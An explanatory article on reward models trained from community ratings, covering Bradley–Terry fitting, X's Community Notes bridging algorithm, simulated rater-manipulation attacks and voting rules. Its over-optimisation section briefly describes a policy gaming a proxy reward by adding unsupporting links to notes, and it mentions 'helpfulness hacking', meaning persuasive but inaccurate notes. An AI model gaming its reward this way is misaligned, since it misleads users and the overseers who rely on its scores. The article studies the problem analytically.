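# Training reward models on community feedback: fairness, trust and over-optimisation

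## Reward models, preference labels and the case for community feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual method for turning a language model that continues text into an assistant that answers the way people want. Developers collect human judgements of the model's answers, train a reward model to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The judgements usually come from a fairly small number of paid annotators. Since about 2024, researchers have proposed collecting them from large, divided populations instead, such as the users who rate fact-checking notes on the social network X, and rewarding answers that opposing camps both rate well. Supporters expect this to make models fairer and increase public trust, but it could also give a model new ways to raise its score without improving its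 answers.

### From two answers to a reward

Training starts with a prompt and two candidate answers. An annotator picks one, and that choice is called a preference label. Sun and van der Schaar note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) that developers ask for comparisons because people find it easier to choose between answers than to write a good one. Many annotation forms offer a finer scale, from "A much better" to "B much better", but Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, that developers often reduce it to a binary choice before training. The label only compares the two answers, so both may be wrong.

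The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns these choices into numbers. It assigns each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and it makes the chance that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ depend only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. The reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. Developers fit it by minimising $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$, summed over all the labelled pairs, where $y^+$ is the answer the annotator chose and $y^-$ is the one they rejected. The loss is large when the network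 confidently ranks a pair the wrong way round. It depends only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every answer would not change the loss.

Developers then freeze the reward model and train the language model against it. At this stage the language model goes by the name of policy, because what matters is its rule for producing answers. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

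Here $\pi$ is the policy, $D$ is the distribution of training prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those prompts and the policy's answers. $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from $\pi_{\text{base}}$. It is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under $\pi$ and its probability under $\pi_{\text{base}}$. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) is an early source for this penalty.

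*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact solution for an idealised policy that can assign any probabilities to answers. In the notation above, the best policy multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales. If two answers differ by half a point of reward, training raises the odds of the better-scored one by a factor of about 1.6 when $\beta = 1$ and about 148 when $\beta = 0.1$. When $\beta$ is small, a small error in the reward can therefore change the policy's behaviour a lot.

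In best-of-n, the developer samples $n$ answers from the language model, scores each with the reward model and keeps the highest. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes this as a mild form of optimisation that needs no training, and computes its KL divergence from the original model as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 0.6 for $n=4$ and 3.2 for $n=64$. The formula is not exact, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) includes a case where the gap between it and the true divergence has no bound. Best-of-n can compete strongly with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that with WebGPT, a model that answers questions using a web browser, the best of 64 answers beat the version trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because 64 attempts let the model visit many more websites.

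### Whose labels, and what one score hides

A reward model's preference labels may come from only a few people. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *WebGPT* (2021) lists 56 contractors, the top five of whom supplied around half of the data. Labelling has since grown into an industry. Lambert describes data vendors with professional workforces and six-week contracts that cost around $500,000 at the small end. He adds that many newer teams use AI judgements instead, and that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown.

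InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The standard way to fit a reward model treats their disagreements as noise around a single true ranking. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested that assumption on two datasets that had kept each annotator's choice. It counted a pair of answers as diverging if annotators disagreed on the winner and at least one preference was more than slight. By that definition, 39% of pairs diverged in one dataset and 24% in the other. When the researchers coded the causes by hand, over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. Reward models nonetheless scored contested pairs about as decisively as agreed ones, even after training on every individual label.

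The study is good evidence that most disagreement is not error. It is weaker evidence about conflicts over values, since much of the disagreement it found was a matter of taste, such as liking long answers. Disputes over safety appeared in 16% of the diverging cases in one dataset and in none in the other.

When annotators are divided by their values, a pooled score doesn't show the division. Suppose 60% of annotators always prefer answer A and 40% always prefer B. The fitted gap between the two answers' scores is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41. If the starting model gave both answers equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the idealised policy will give A about 58 times as often as B, so 40% of annotators will almost never get the answer they want. The gap would be the same if every annotator were torn and chose A six times in ten.

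Pooling is therefore a voting rule, even if nobody chose it as one. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and an unrestricted reward, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda score, the probability that a random annotator prefers the answer to a randomly drawn rival. This complicates the case against standard practice, because Borda already tends to favour answers that nobody strongly dislikes over polarising ones. But developers often take a majority vote on each pair before fitting, which discards the size of the split and replaces Borda with a different rule.

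Better raters cannot fix every gap, because annotators can only choose among the answers they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their choices with the answers of 21 language models. The models' English answers clustered around secular and self-expressive values and matched only 41% of the human preference scores. Among sets of four candidate answers to the same prompt, on average only 15% contained one reflecting traditional values. Asking a model for four answers with diverse values raised that to 60%.

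### Four kinds of community feedback

Community feedback means ratings, votes or reactions from a large population of users. The term covers at least four kinds of data, and a result about one kind is weak evidence about the others.

Pooled reactions are the simplest form of community feedback. A user sees one answer and clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the developer adds up the clicks. This data is cheap to collect and comes from real use, but it over-represents users who choose to click. Users also usually rate answers to their own questions, so an answer that flatters their views can score well.

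On public sites such as Arena, people vote between two responses to the same prompt. The shared prompt makes the comparison cleaner, and the votes fit the Bradley–Terry formula directly. However, the voters are whoever visits the site, and the totals still hide disagreements between groups of voters. Some companies use such votes only to compare finished models, not to train them.

Group-tagged ratings include information about the rater. Zhang and colleagues at Meta released the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from annotators in five countries, in samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. With tags, a developer can check whether a reward model works for each group and choose openly how to weigh the groups. But someone must first decide which groups count, and a tag such as age may not capture how people actually disagree. The developer must also still decide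 how to combine the ratings, and pooling them again produces a single hidden compromise between groups.

A bridging score combines ratings so that an item scores high only when raters who usually disagree both rate it well. Community Notes, the program through which X users add context to misleading posts, uses past ratings to infer which raters usually disagree, so it needs no demographic labels. Its algorithm separates the part of a note's ratings that raters' viewpoints explain from the remainder, and scores the note on the remainder. This approach could identify content that opposing camps accept, but it may also favor bland content and give low scores to accurate notes that one camp resents. It also cannot correct an error that all camps make in the same direction.

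### Two proposals

Li, De and colleagues (2025), several of whom work on Community Notes at X, proposed reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF) in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. In their plan, people and language models both write notes, but only people rate them, and the ratings are used to train the models. They contrast this with RLHF, which relies on pairwise choices from a small group of labellers. An RLCF reward model would instead predict how various types of user would rate a note and combine the predictions into a bridging score. They argue, but do not test, that trust in Community Notes comes from who evaluates the notes rather than who drafts them. The risks they name include "helpfulness hacking", where a model learns to write notes that are persuasive but inaccurate. Confusingly, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific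 Taste*, use the same name for a method whose reward model predicts which of two papers will have more citations. That method pools citations from a whole field and has no bridging step.

The other proposal is older and more general. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, proposed reinforcement learning from collective human feedback (RLCHF), which adds an explicit aggregation rule to RLHF. In one version a jury replaces the single annotator: each member ranks the candidate answers, a voting rule merges the rankings, and the reward model learns from the merged ranking. In another version a model $\psi(x, f_i, y)$ predicts the rating that a person with features $f_i$ would give. The developer draws $N$ sets of features to represent everyone the system affects, and a function $W$ combines the $N$ predictions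 into the reward:

$$r(x,y) = W\big(\psi(x,f_1,y),\ldots,\psi(x,f_N,y)\big)$$

RLCF has much the same form, with a bridging score in place of $W$. Conitzer and colleagues leave $W$ open, but they show why the choice matters with an example in which 23 voters rank three options and three respectable voting rules produce three different winners from the same ballots. They expect explicit aggregation to bring a fairer system, more accurate feedback on factual questions and broader buy-in, but theirs is a position paper that offers these benefits as reasons to do the research. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) reports that RLHF still rarely uses mechanisms from social choice, the theory of collective decisions.

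Both proposals concern training a model on community ratings. This differs from only asking a community to judge a model's notes, and from using a system that drafts several notes and submits the one with the highest predicted rating.

### Fairness and trust as measurable claims

"Fairer" and "more trusted" can each mean several things, and a method may do well on one measure and badly on another.

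| Claim | How to measure it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reward accuracy for each group | The share of a group's own comparisons, held back from training, in which the reward model gives the group's preferred answer the higher score | Whether the policy's answers get better |
| Satisfaction of the worst-off group | Each group's average rating of the policy's answers, taking the lowest | What the other groups gave up |
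| Acceptance across groups | The share of answers that raters in every opposed group rate well | Whether the answers are true |
| Stated trust | Survey replies on whether people trust the system or believe its output | Whether it deserves the trust |

A reward model's overall accuracy can hide unfairness between groups. If the model ranks pairs correctly 78% of the time for one group and 58% for another, and the first group supplies four-fifths of the test data, overall accuracy is 74%. Even equal accuracy across groups would not guarantee a fair policy, because a reward model with good aggregation properties need not produce a policy that has them, as Halpern and colleagues stress.

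Fairness of this kind can lower average satisfaction. For example, with two groups of equal size, one policy might satisfy 90% of the first group and 50% of the second, an average of 70%. Another might satisfy 65% of each, which is better for the worst-off group but lowers the average to 65%. Measurement can show this trade-off, but choosing between the policies is a question of values.

### Over-optimisation

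The reward model's score is a proxy reward, the measured quantity that training increases. A gold reward is a more trusted measure of what people want, which developers keep out of training and use as a check. Over-optimisation means increasing the proxy reward so far that the gold reward levels off or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it more strictly, requiring the true reward to decline.

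Suppose a model is trained to write notes, its raters like notes that cite sources, and the reward model has learned to favour links. Early in training, the policy adds one good source to each note, and both the predicted rating and the accuracy improve. Later it adds five links to every note, including some to pages that do not support the claim. The predicted rating keeps rising, but a fact-checker who opens the links finds that the notes are getting worse. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes this pattern as typical, with the true objective improving early and then deteriorating. It distinguishes the pattern from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* traced the pattern in a synthetic setting, with a fixed reward model replacing the human judges.

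The right gold standard for testing a reward model depends on the type of error being tested for. Fresh ratings from the same people will show where the model has mispredicted their preferences, but will repeat the raters' own mistakes, such as being too easily impressed by links. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* warns that testing a model on the workforce that trained it shows that the model fits those evaluators, but not whether they capture what its developers care about. The same limit applies to a community that supplies the training ratings, however diverse it is, so a check on accuracy has to come from outside that community.

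## How Community Notes turns ratings from opposed groups into one score

Volunteers on X rate each proposed note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, which the scoring software converts to 1, 0.5 and 0. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) counted about 133 million ratings of 1.87 million notes in the data X published in June 2025, or roughly 71 ratings per note. Each rater sees only a small fraction of the notes, so a note's plain average would depend heavily on who happened to rate it. X instead uses matrix factorisation, a technique that recommender systems use to predict missing ratings, to separate a note's quality from its raters' leanings.

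### What goes into a predicted rating

The software predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as a sum of four terms:

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

The constant $\mu$ is the general tendency of raters to find notes helpful. The rater intercept $i_u$ measures how generous one rater is, so a person who clicks Helpful on everything gets a high $i_u$ and does little to raise any one note's score. The rater factor $f_u$ and the note factor $f_n$ place the rater and the note on the main line of disagreement. Their product $f_u f_n$ accounts for viewpoint and is positive when the two factors have the same sign. The note intercept $i_n$ is the remaining approval, which neither generosity nor viewpoint explains, and X uses it as the note's helpfulness score.

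For example, a note might have $i_n = 0.3$ and $f_n = -0.3$, and two equally generous raters might each have $i_u = 0.2$. Truong and colleagues report that X's algorithm estimates $\mu$ at 0.17 on the full data. If the first rater has $f_u = -0.8$, they share the note's leaning, and the predicted rating is $0.17 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.24 = 0.91$. If the second has $f_u = +0.8$, the last term changes sign and the predicted rating drops to 0.43, but the note's score, $i_n$, is still 0.3.

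The software infers the factors by searching for the numbers that best reproduce the known ratings. If one group of raters keeps approving notes that another group rejects, giving the two groups factors with opposite signs reduces the error. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the signs are arbitrary. Reversing the sign of every rater and note factor leaves the predictions unchanged, so a negative factor does not by itself mean "left".

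Once the software has estimates for the raters, scoring a note amounts to fitting a straight line to its ratings, minus $\mu$ and $i_u$, plotted against the raters' factors, $f_u$. The line's slope is $f_n$, and its height at $f_u = 0$ is $i_n$. A steep line means that approval depends on which side the rater is on, while a high, flat line means that both sides approve.

### Three notes and two winners

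Suppose 70% of raters are on the left, with a factor of −1, and 30% are on the right, with a factor of +1. Suppose also that $\mu$ and every $i_u$ are zero, and that there are none of the penalties that the real system adds.

| Note | Mean rating, left | Mean rating, right | Pooled mean | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.70 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
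| C | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.62 | +0.2 | 0.7 |

The pooled mean for A is $0.7 \times 1.0 + 0.3 \times 0.0 = 0.70$, so A wins on a plain average even though everyone on the right rejects it. The intercept is the height of the line halfway between the two groups, which is $(1.0 + 0.0)/2 = 0.5$ for A and $(0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.7$ for C, so C wins on the intercept. The size of the left-wing majority doesn't affect the intercept, because the line passes through the two group means however many people are in each group.

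C's win over B is less clearly a success. The left rates C lower than B, but C wins because the right rates it so highly. The intercept averages the two camps, so high ratings from one can make up for lower ratings from the other. A hypothetical note with means of 1.0 and 0.3 would have an intercept of 0.65 and would also beat B. A rule that scored each note by the lower of its two means would choose B.

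The example also assumes that zero lies midway between the groups, which the ratings alone cannot establish. Adding a constant $c$ to every rater factor and subtracting $c f_n$ from every note intercept leaves each predicted rating unchanged. If the groups sat at −0.6 and +1.4, which puts the average rater at zero, the three intercepts would equal the pooled means and A would again score highest. In the real system, the penalties determine where zero falls. How far the score offsets a larger group therefore depends on both the fitted positions and the formula.

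### Penalties, thresholds and filters

The software chooses its numbers by minimising

$$\sum (r_{un} - \hat r_{un})^2 + \lambda_i\,(i_u^2 + i_n^2 + \mu^2) + \lambda_f\,(f_u^2 + f_n^2)$$

with $\lambda_i = 0.15$ and $\lambda_f = 0.03$. The first part measures how badly the predictions miss. The rest is regularisation, a penalty on large values that pulls every estimate towards zero unless the ratings give good reason to move it.

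Regularisation mainly affects notes with few ratings. Write $d_{un}$ for a rating after subtracting $\mu$, the rater's generosity and the viewpoint term. If the note factor stays fixed, then as Goyal and colleagues show, the estimated intercept is

$$\hat i_n = \frac{\sum_u d_{un}}{N_n + \lambda}$$

where $N_n$ is the number of ratings and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty in this form. Take $\lambda = 5$ for illustration, and a note whose adjusted ratings average 0.6. After five ratings its score is $3/10 = 0.30$, after 20 it is 0.48, and after 100 it is 0.57. With a threshold of 0.4, the note would need more than ten ratings to qualify, however enthusiastic the first few were.

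The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors, which matters when only one side rates a note. Suppose every rater of a note has a factor of −1 and their adjusted ratings average 0.9. The model can fit these ratings equally well by treating the note as excellent or as appealing only to that side. The fit with the smallest total penalty attributes about five-sixths of the approval to the note factor, roughly −0.75, and only a sixth to the intercept, roughly 0.15. Praise from one side therefore raises the intercept very little until raters from the other side also approve of the note.

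In the version of the code that Truong and colleagues ran, from June 2025, a note needs an intercept above 0.4 and a note factor between −0.5 and +0.5 to gain Helpful status, which makes it visible to everyone. The cap on the factor blocks notes that score well but still split the camps sharply. (The intercepts in the A/B/C example are not comparable with 0.4, because that example set $\mu$ and the rater intercepts to zero.)

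X adds other rules to this basic one. After a first round of scoring, it drops raters whose judgements fit the outcomes poorly and scores the notes again. According to X's *Contributor scores*, a person's ratings count in the second round only if they have rated at least ten notes that each have five or more ratings, and their helpfulness score is at least 0.66. That score reflects how often their ratings match the notes' final status. X (2025) also describes a higher threshold for notes that get unexpectedly many "Incorrect" ratings from people who would normally be unlikely to choose that label.

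Under the scoring guide that X revised in March 2025, a note that qualifies must still wait at least 30 minutes so that more ratings can be gathered, and up to 180 minutes if a separate statistical model predicts that the note will lose its status. That model can only postpone the decision; the final status depends on matrix factorisation.

These rules make the filter strict and slow. Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that 8.3% of notes submitted between January 2021 and January 2025 reached Helpful status, after an average of 26 hours. Slowness is also a complaint in *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), an outside submission to the body that reviews Meta's content decisions. It links that criticism to a new way of aggregating ratings, which X announced as a pilot in November 2025, so the thresholds above may change.

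The same submission argues for open data, noting that its own analysis was possible only because X publishes its code and ratings. Meta runs a similar program, and its *Community Notes* describes the same kind of bridging system, in which contributors must submit ten ratings before their ratings count. But Truong and colleagues found that neither Meta nor TikTok gave outsiders access to its data or algorithm, so almost all the detailed evidence on how such scoring behaves comes from X.

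### What the score does not measure

The formula has no term for whether a note is true, so a mistake that both camps share, such as taking fluent writing for accuracy, produces a high, flat line and a good score. The rule about "Incorrect" ratings helps only if some raters notice the error. Truong and colleagues acknowledge earlier studies that found published notes to be generally accurate. Those findings describe the people who were rating at the time, and they might not hold after a change in who writes the notes or how persuasive they are.

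Another limit is that the model captures only one line of disagreement. Suppose that line is politics, and that half of each political camp is under 40 and half is over. If everyone under 40 rates a note 1.0 and everyone over 40 rates it 0.4, the average is 0.7 in both camps. The note gets an intercept of 0.7 and a slope of zero, which looks like agreement between left and right, and the score doesn't show that older raters rated it lower. Truong and colleagues list race, gender, age and economic status among the dimensions that one number may miss.

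Goyal and colleagues defend using a single factor by pointing to the US Congress, where one dimension explains over 83% of the variation in roll-call votes. They also argue that extra factors would add noise because a typical rater scores fewer than 1% of notes. Their own results only partly support using one factor. When they held back a fifth of the ratings and predicted them, the standard model's squared error was 0.082 with one factor and 0.071 with two, a drop of about 13%, so there does seem to be real structure that one factor misses. But their concern about noise was justified for notes with few ratings. When they compared early estimates of a note's quality with the same model's later estimate, the error after ten ratings was 0.82 with one factor and 0.96 with two. By 160 ratings, the two-factor model was slightly ahead. A second factor would probably make the score more faithful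 for heavily rated notes but less reliable for new ones, which matters because a note can do the most good in its first hours.

The method can correct for having more left-wing than right-wing raters, at least when the fit places zero well, but it cannot estimate the opinions of people who never rate, so they have no effect on the score. The score reflects only the right-wing users who rate, and they may differ from other right-wing users in how much time they have or how strongly they feel. Volunteers also choose which notes to rate. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, scoring became less accurate when raters mostly rated notes that shared their own leaning, and more accurate when they mostly rated notes from the other side.

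### Attacks by raters

A score based on volunteers' ratings gives people a reason to rate dishonestly. *As tech companies further embrace community notes*, published in Columbia Journalism Review, describes a Telegram channel that asked its subscribers to give a "not helpful" rating to a note on one of the channel's own X posts, which made an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and drug use. The note had reached Helpful status and later lost it, though the appeal may not have been the cause.

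The damage such campaigns do is hard to measure with real data because nobody knows which raters are honest or how good each note really is. Truong and colleagues therefore ran X's open-source code on simulated ratings. They gave 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters known values for helpfulness, generosity and viewpoint, and generated 1.84 million ratings in a pattern that matched the real network of raters and notes. They then compared the notes the code published with the notes it should have published. The two main error rates are the suppression rate, which is the share of helpful notes that stay hidden, and the pollution rate, which is the share of published notes that are unhelpful.

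The code made many mistakes even with honest raters. When 2,000 raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, the suppression rate was only 1.3%. When each rater rated only some of the notes, as happens in practice, suppression and pollution were both 30–40% in the most favourable setting. Suppression passed 80% when raters varied widely in generosity, and pollution approached 80% when the notes were highly polarised. However, in the setting without dishonest raters or polarisation, published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than a perfect selection would have been, which suggests that most wrongly published notes were close to the threshold.

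Dishonest raters caused far more damage. The researchers added raters who rated poor notes normally but reversed their ratings on good ones. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, without any coordination, every helpful note stayed hidden and every published note was unhelpful. A coordinated group that attacked only notes of one leaning needed about 20% of raters to suppress all its targets. Publication of targeted notes fell from around 20% to around 1%, while notes of the other leaning were almost unaffected. The often-quoted range of 5–20% reflects different assumptions about the honest raters. If they are polarised and mostly rate one side's notes, the share of dishonest raters needed for near-total suppression falls to as little as 5%.

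The rater filter removes people whose ratings do not match the final outcomes. It works well while dishonest raters are few, but it fails once there are enough of them to change the outcomes, because their ratings then match.

These percentages depend on how the simulation was set up. The simulated attackers always know which notes are truly helpful, but real attackers would not. On X, 5% of the 1.15 million raters would be about 58,000 people acting together. But the simulated attackers target every helpful note of one leaning. A group trying to suppress a single note would only have to outweigh that note's other raters, and the average note has about 71 ratings. The simulation is better evidence of how the system fails, quite suddenly and on one side only, than of how many attackers it would take on X.

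### Weighting raters by their record

Goyal and colleagues propose changing the formula itself. In X's basic model, every rater has the same influence on a note's quality once the software has allowed for generosity and viewpoint. Their quality-sensitive matrix factorisation (QS-MF) gives each rater a further number, $\rho_u$, which multiplies the note intercept:

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + \rho_u\, i_n + f_u f_n$$

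A rater whose adjusted ratings rise and fall with the estimated quality of notes gets a high $\rho_u$. Someone who votes purely by party, at random or always the same way gets a low one. A penalty pulls $\rho_u$ towards 1, so newcomers start with ordinary influence. The estimated quality of a note is then a weighted combination of its adjusted ratings:

$$\hat i_n = \frac{\sum_u \rho_u d_{un}}{\sum_u \rho_u^2 + \lambda}$$

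Suppose two reliable raters give a note adjusted ratings of 0.6 and an attacker gives it −0.5. If we ignore $\lambda$, equal weights produce a score of $0.7/3 = 0.23$. If the attacker's weight is 0.5 and the others' is 1, the score is $0.95/2.25 = 0.42$, so the attacker still lowers the score, but by less.

QS-MF avoids favouring extreme partisans by removing the viewpoint term before it assesses a rater's record. The resulting weights have almost no correlation with how partisan a rater is (−0.075). Goyal and colleagues found that a more obvious fix, giving more weight to the raters whose behaviour the model predicts best, does favour extreme partisans, because they are very predictable.

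They evaluated the method on 45 million ratings of political notes from the six months before the 2024 US election. The weights seem to capture a stable trait. When the researchers randomly split each rater's history in half, a simple measure of quality sensitivity correlated at 0.41 between the halves, and at 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings. QS-MF needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the basic model to reach the same accuracy. To test resistance to coordinated attacks, they added ratings of zero from groups of partisans to well-regarded notes of the opposite leaning. The scores of those notes moved 8–39% less under QS-MF than under the basic model, measured by squared displacement.

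The paper acknowledges a weakness in how it measured the gain in speed. The true quality of real notes is unknown, so the researchers compared each model's early estimates with its later ones, and a model that settled quickly on a wrong answer would look good. To address this, they used synthetic ratings where the true quality was known. The squared error of the quality estimates fell from 0.194 to 0.143 with 30% bad raters, but only from 0.107 to 0.101 with none, so most of the benefit depends on having bad raters to discount.

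QS-MF only partly addresses the attacks that Truong and colleagues simulated. The largest coordinated attack in its evaluation used 7,756 raters, under 2% of the total and well below the 5–20% at which X's scoring collapsed. The evaluation measured how far scores moved, but not how many notes would have lost Helpful status. It also compared QS-MF with the factorisation alone, without X's filter for unreliable raters, so the improvement over X's full system could be smaller. Goyal and colleagues concede that an attacker could rate honestly for months to build up influence and then use it on a few targets, or that a large enough group could shift the quality estimates that the method uses to assess every rater.

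Using such a score as a reward has a deeper limitation, because QS-MF measures a rater's reliability by agreement with the other raters, after allowing for viewpoint. An expert who spots a flaw that most people miss will look unreliable on that note. Goyal and colleagues expect the expert's reliability score to recover once later ratings agree with the expert, but that requires the other raters to discover their mistake. If they never do, the method gives more weight to the people who share the error.

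## Other rules for combining the preferences of different groups

Of the three example notes, C ranks highest under the bridging score, A under a plain average, and B under a rule that scores each note by its least satisfied group.

The Borda count uses only the order in which people rank the options. With three notes, each rater gives two points to their favourite, one to the next and none to the last. The left's ratings order the notes A, B, C, and the right's order them C, B, A. Because 70% of raters are on the left, A averages 1.4 points, B 1.0 and C 0.6, so A wins. If each group cast a single ballot whatever its size, all three notes would tie.

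Choosing between these rules is a value judgement that more ratings would not settle. An average lets the satisfaction of many people outweigh complete rejection by a few. The worst-off rule prevents that, but it can give a very small group control over the result, and it only makes sense if a rating of 0.6 means the same thing in both groups. If people on the right simply rate everything more harshly, the rule will keep favouring their choices for no good reason. Borda needs no such comparison, because it ignores strength of feeling. The right rates C far above B (0.9 to 0.6) and the left rates B only slightly above C (0.6 to 0.5), but each rater's preference counts for one point. B therefore beats C under Borda but loses to it on the plain average.

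### The voting rule inside ordinary preference training

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting ranks answers by their Borda count even when preference labels depend on "hidden context". They use that term for anything that affects an annotator's choice but that the reward model does not receive as input, such as the annotator's identity. With $M$ candidate answers, they write the Borda count as

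$$BC(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{y'} p(y \succ y')$$

Here $p(y \succ y')$ is the share of all choices between the two answers that go to $y$. Besides unlimited data and an unrestricted reward, the proof requires comparisons spread evenly over all pairs. Leaving aside a small penalty that keeps the scores finite, the best fit satisfies, for every answer $y$,

$$\sum_{y'} \sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big) = \sum_{y'} p(y \succ y')$$

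The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $y$, and the right side is the number $y$ actually gets. Predicted wins rise with $r(y)$, so an answer with more actual wins must have a higher score.

This calculation does not measure how strongly each person prefers the answer they chose. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that advises school students on applying to college. Most of the customers who supply feedback have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant makes the answer one point less useful to 80% of students and twenty points more useful to the other 20%. The average student gains 3.2 points, but the answer that mentions the grant wins only 20% of comparisons, so training discourages it.

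The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if disagreement among annotators acts like random noise that is the same for every answer. Without that condition, the two can differ even when, in every pair, most people prefer the answer with the higher average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average ranking from comparisons alone. They do not treat this as purely a defect, since a rule that gave full weight to strong feelings could favour the people with the most extreme preferences.

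The result also means that preference training inherits Borda's known weaknesses. One is that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the two groups in the notes example were split 60–40, A would beat B by 1.2 points to 1.0. By pretending that B was their favourite, raters on the right could raise its score to 1.4 and defeat A, the note they like least.

Adding near-copies of an answer can also change which answer wins. Suppose the 70–30 split also includes two copies of B that everyone likes slightly less than B itself. Each rater now awards between zero and four points, A averages 2.8 and B averages 3.0, so B wins although nobody has changed their mind. This could matter in practice because the candidate answers often come from one language model and resemble each other. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites work from 2025 showing that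 a reweighted Bradley–Terry loss can protect the ranking against such copies.

### Predicting a range of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer. In the simpler version, the model outputs an average score $\bar r(y)$ and a spread $s(y)$, and the predicted chance that someone prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

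$$P(y \succ y') = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\bar r(y)-\bar r(y')}{\sqrt{s(y)^2+s(y')^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by one point and both spreads are 0.5, the model predicts a 92% win rate. With spreads of 2 it predicts 64%. The model can therefore explain a divided vote by a wide spread, where an ordinary reward model could only bring the two scores closer together. A second version predicts probabilities for a fixed set of score levels.

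The researchers tested both versions on a public dataset in which half the labels say which answer is more helpful and half say which is less harmful. The reward models did not see which instruction an annotator had followed. Using pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, the researchers measured how often a reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one. An ordinary reward model did so in 25.1% of cases. The version with fixed score levels did so in 32.1% of cases when the researchers ranked answers by their average predicted score, but in only 13.4% when they ranked answers by the bottom 1% of the predicted range. With the second ranking, its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model.

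Scoring an answer by the bottom of its range is close to the worst-off rule, and it would pick B from the three notes. The experiment concerned a conflict between two labelling instructions, which is cleaner than a conflict between groups of people. It also tested only how the reward models ranked answers, without using those models to train a chatbot. The formula treats the scores of two answers as independent, so it can show that opinion on A is divided, but not that the people who dislike A are the ones who love C.

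The predicted spread may be most useful as a warning that a dataset contains conflicting standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues computed the share of variation in scores that the answers explain. In the simpler version, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone, but only 0.53 when the two were mixed. A developer could detect the conflict from such a drop even if nobody recorded who used which standard.

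### Two axioms that Bradley–Terry fitting violates

Another way to judge a rule is to check whether it satisfies axioms, the social choice term for properties that any acceptable rule should have. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) examines two. Pareto optimality requires the reward model to rank one answer above another if everyone prefers the first. Pairwise majority consistency applies when a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of answers. The reward model must then produce that ranking if it can express it.

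The Borda count satisfies the Pareto axiom but not majority consistency. Ge and colleagues showed that Bradley–Terry fitting can violate both when the reward model is restricted to a linear form, in which each answer has a fixed list of numerical features and its score is a weighted sum of them. This corresponds to freezing a language model and training only a final layer. The violations occur even if every person ranks all the answers, and they also affect a broad family of other convex loss functions.

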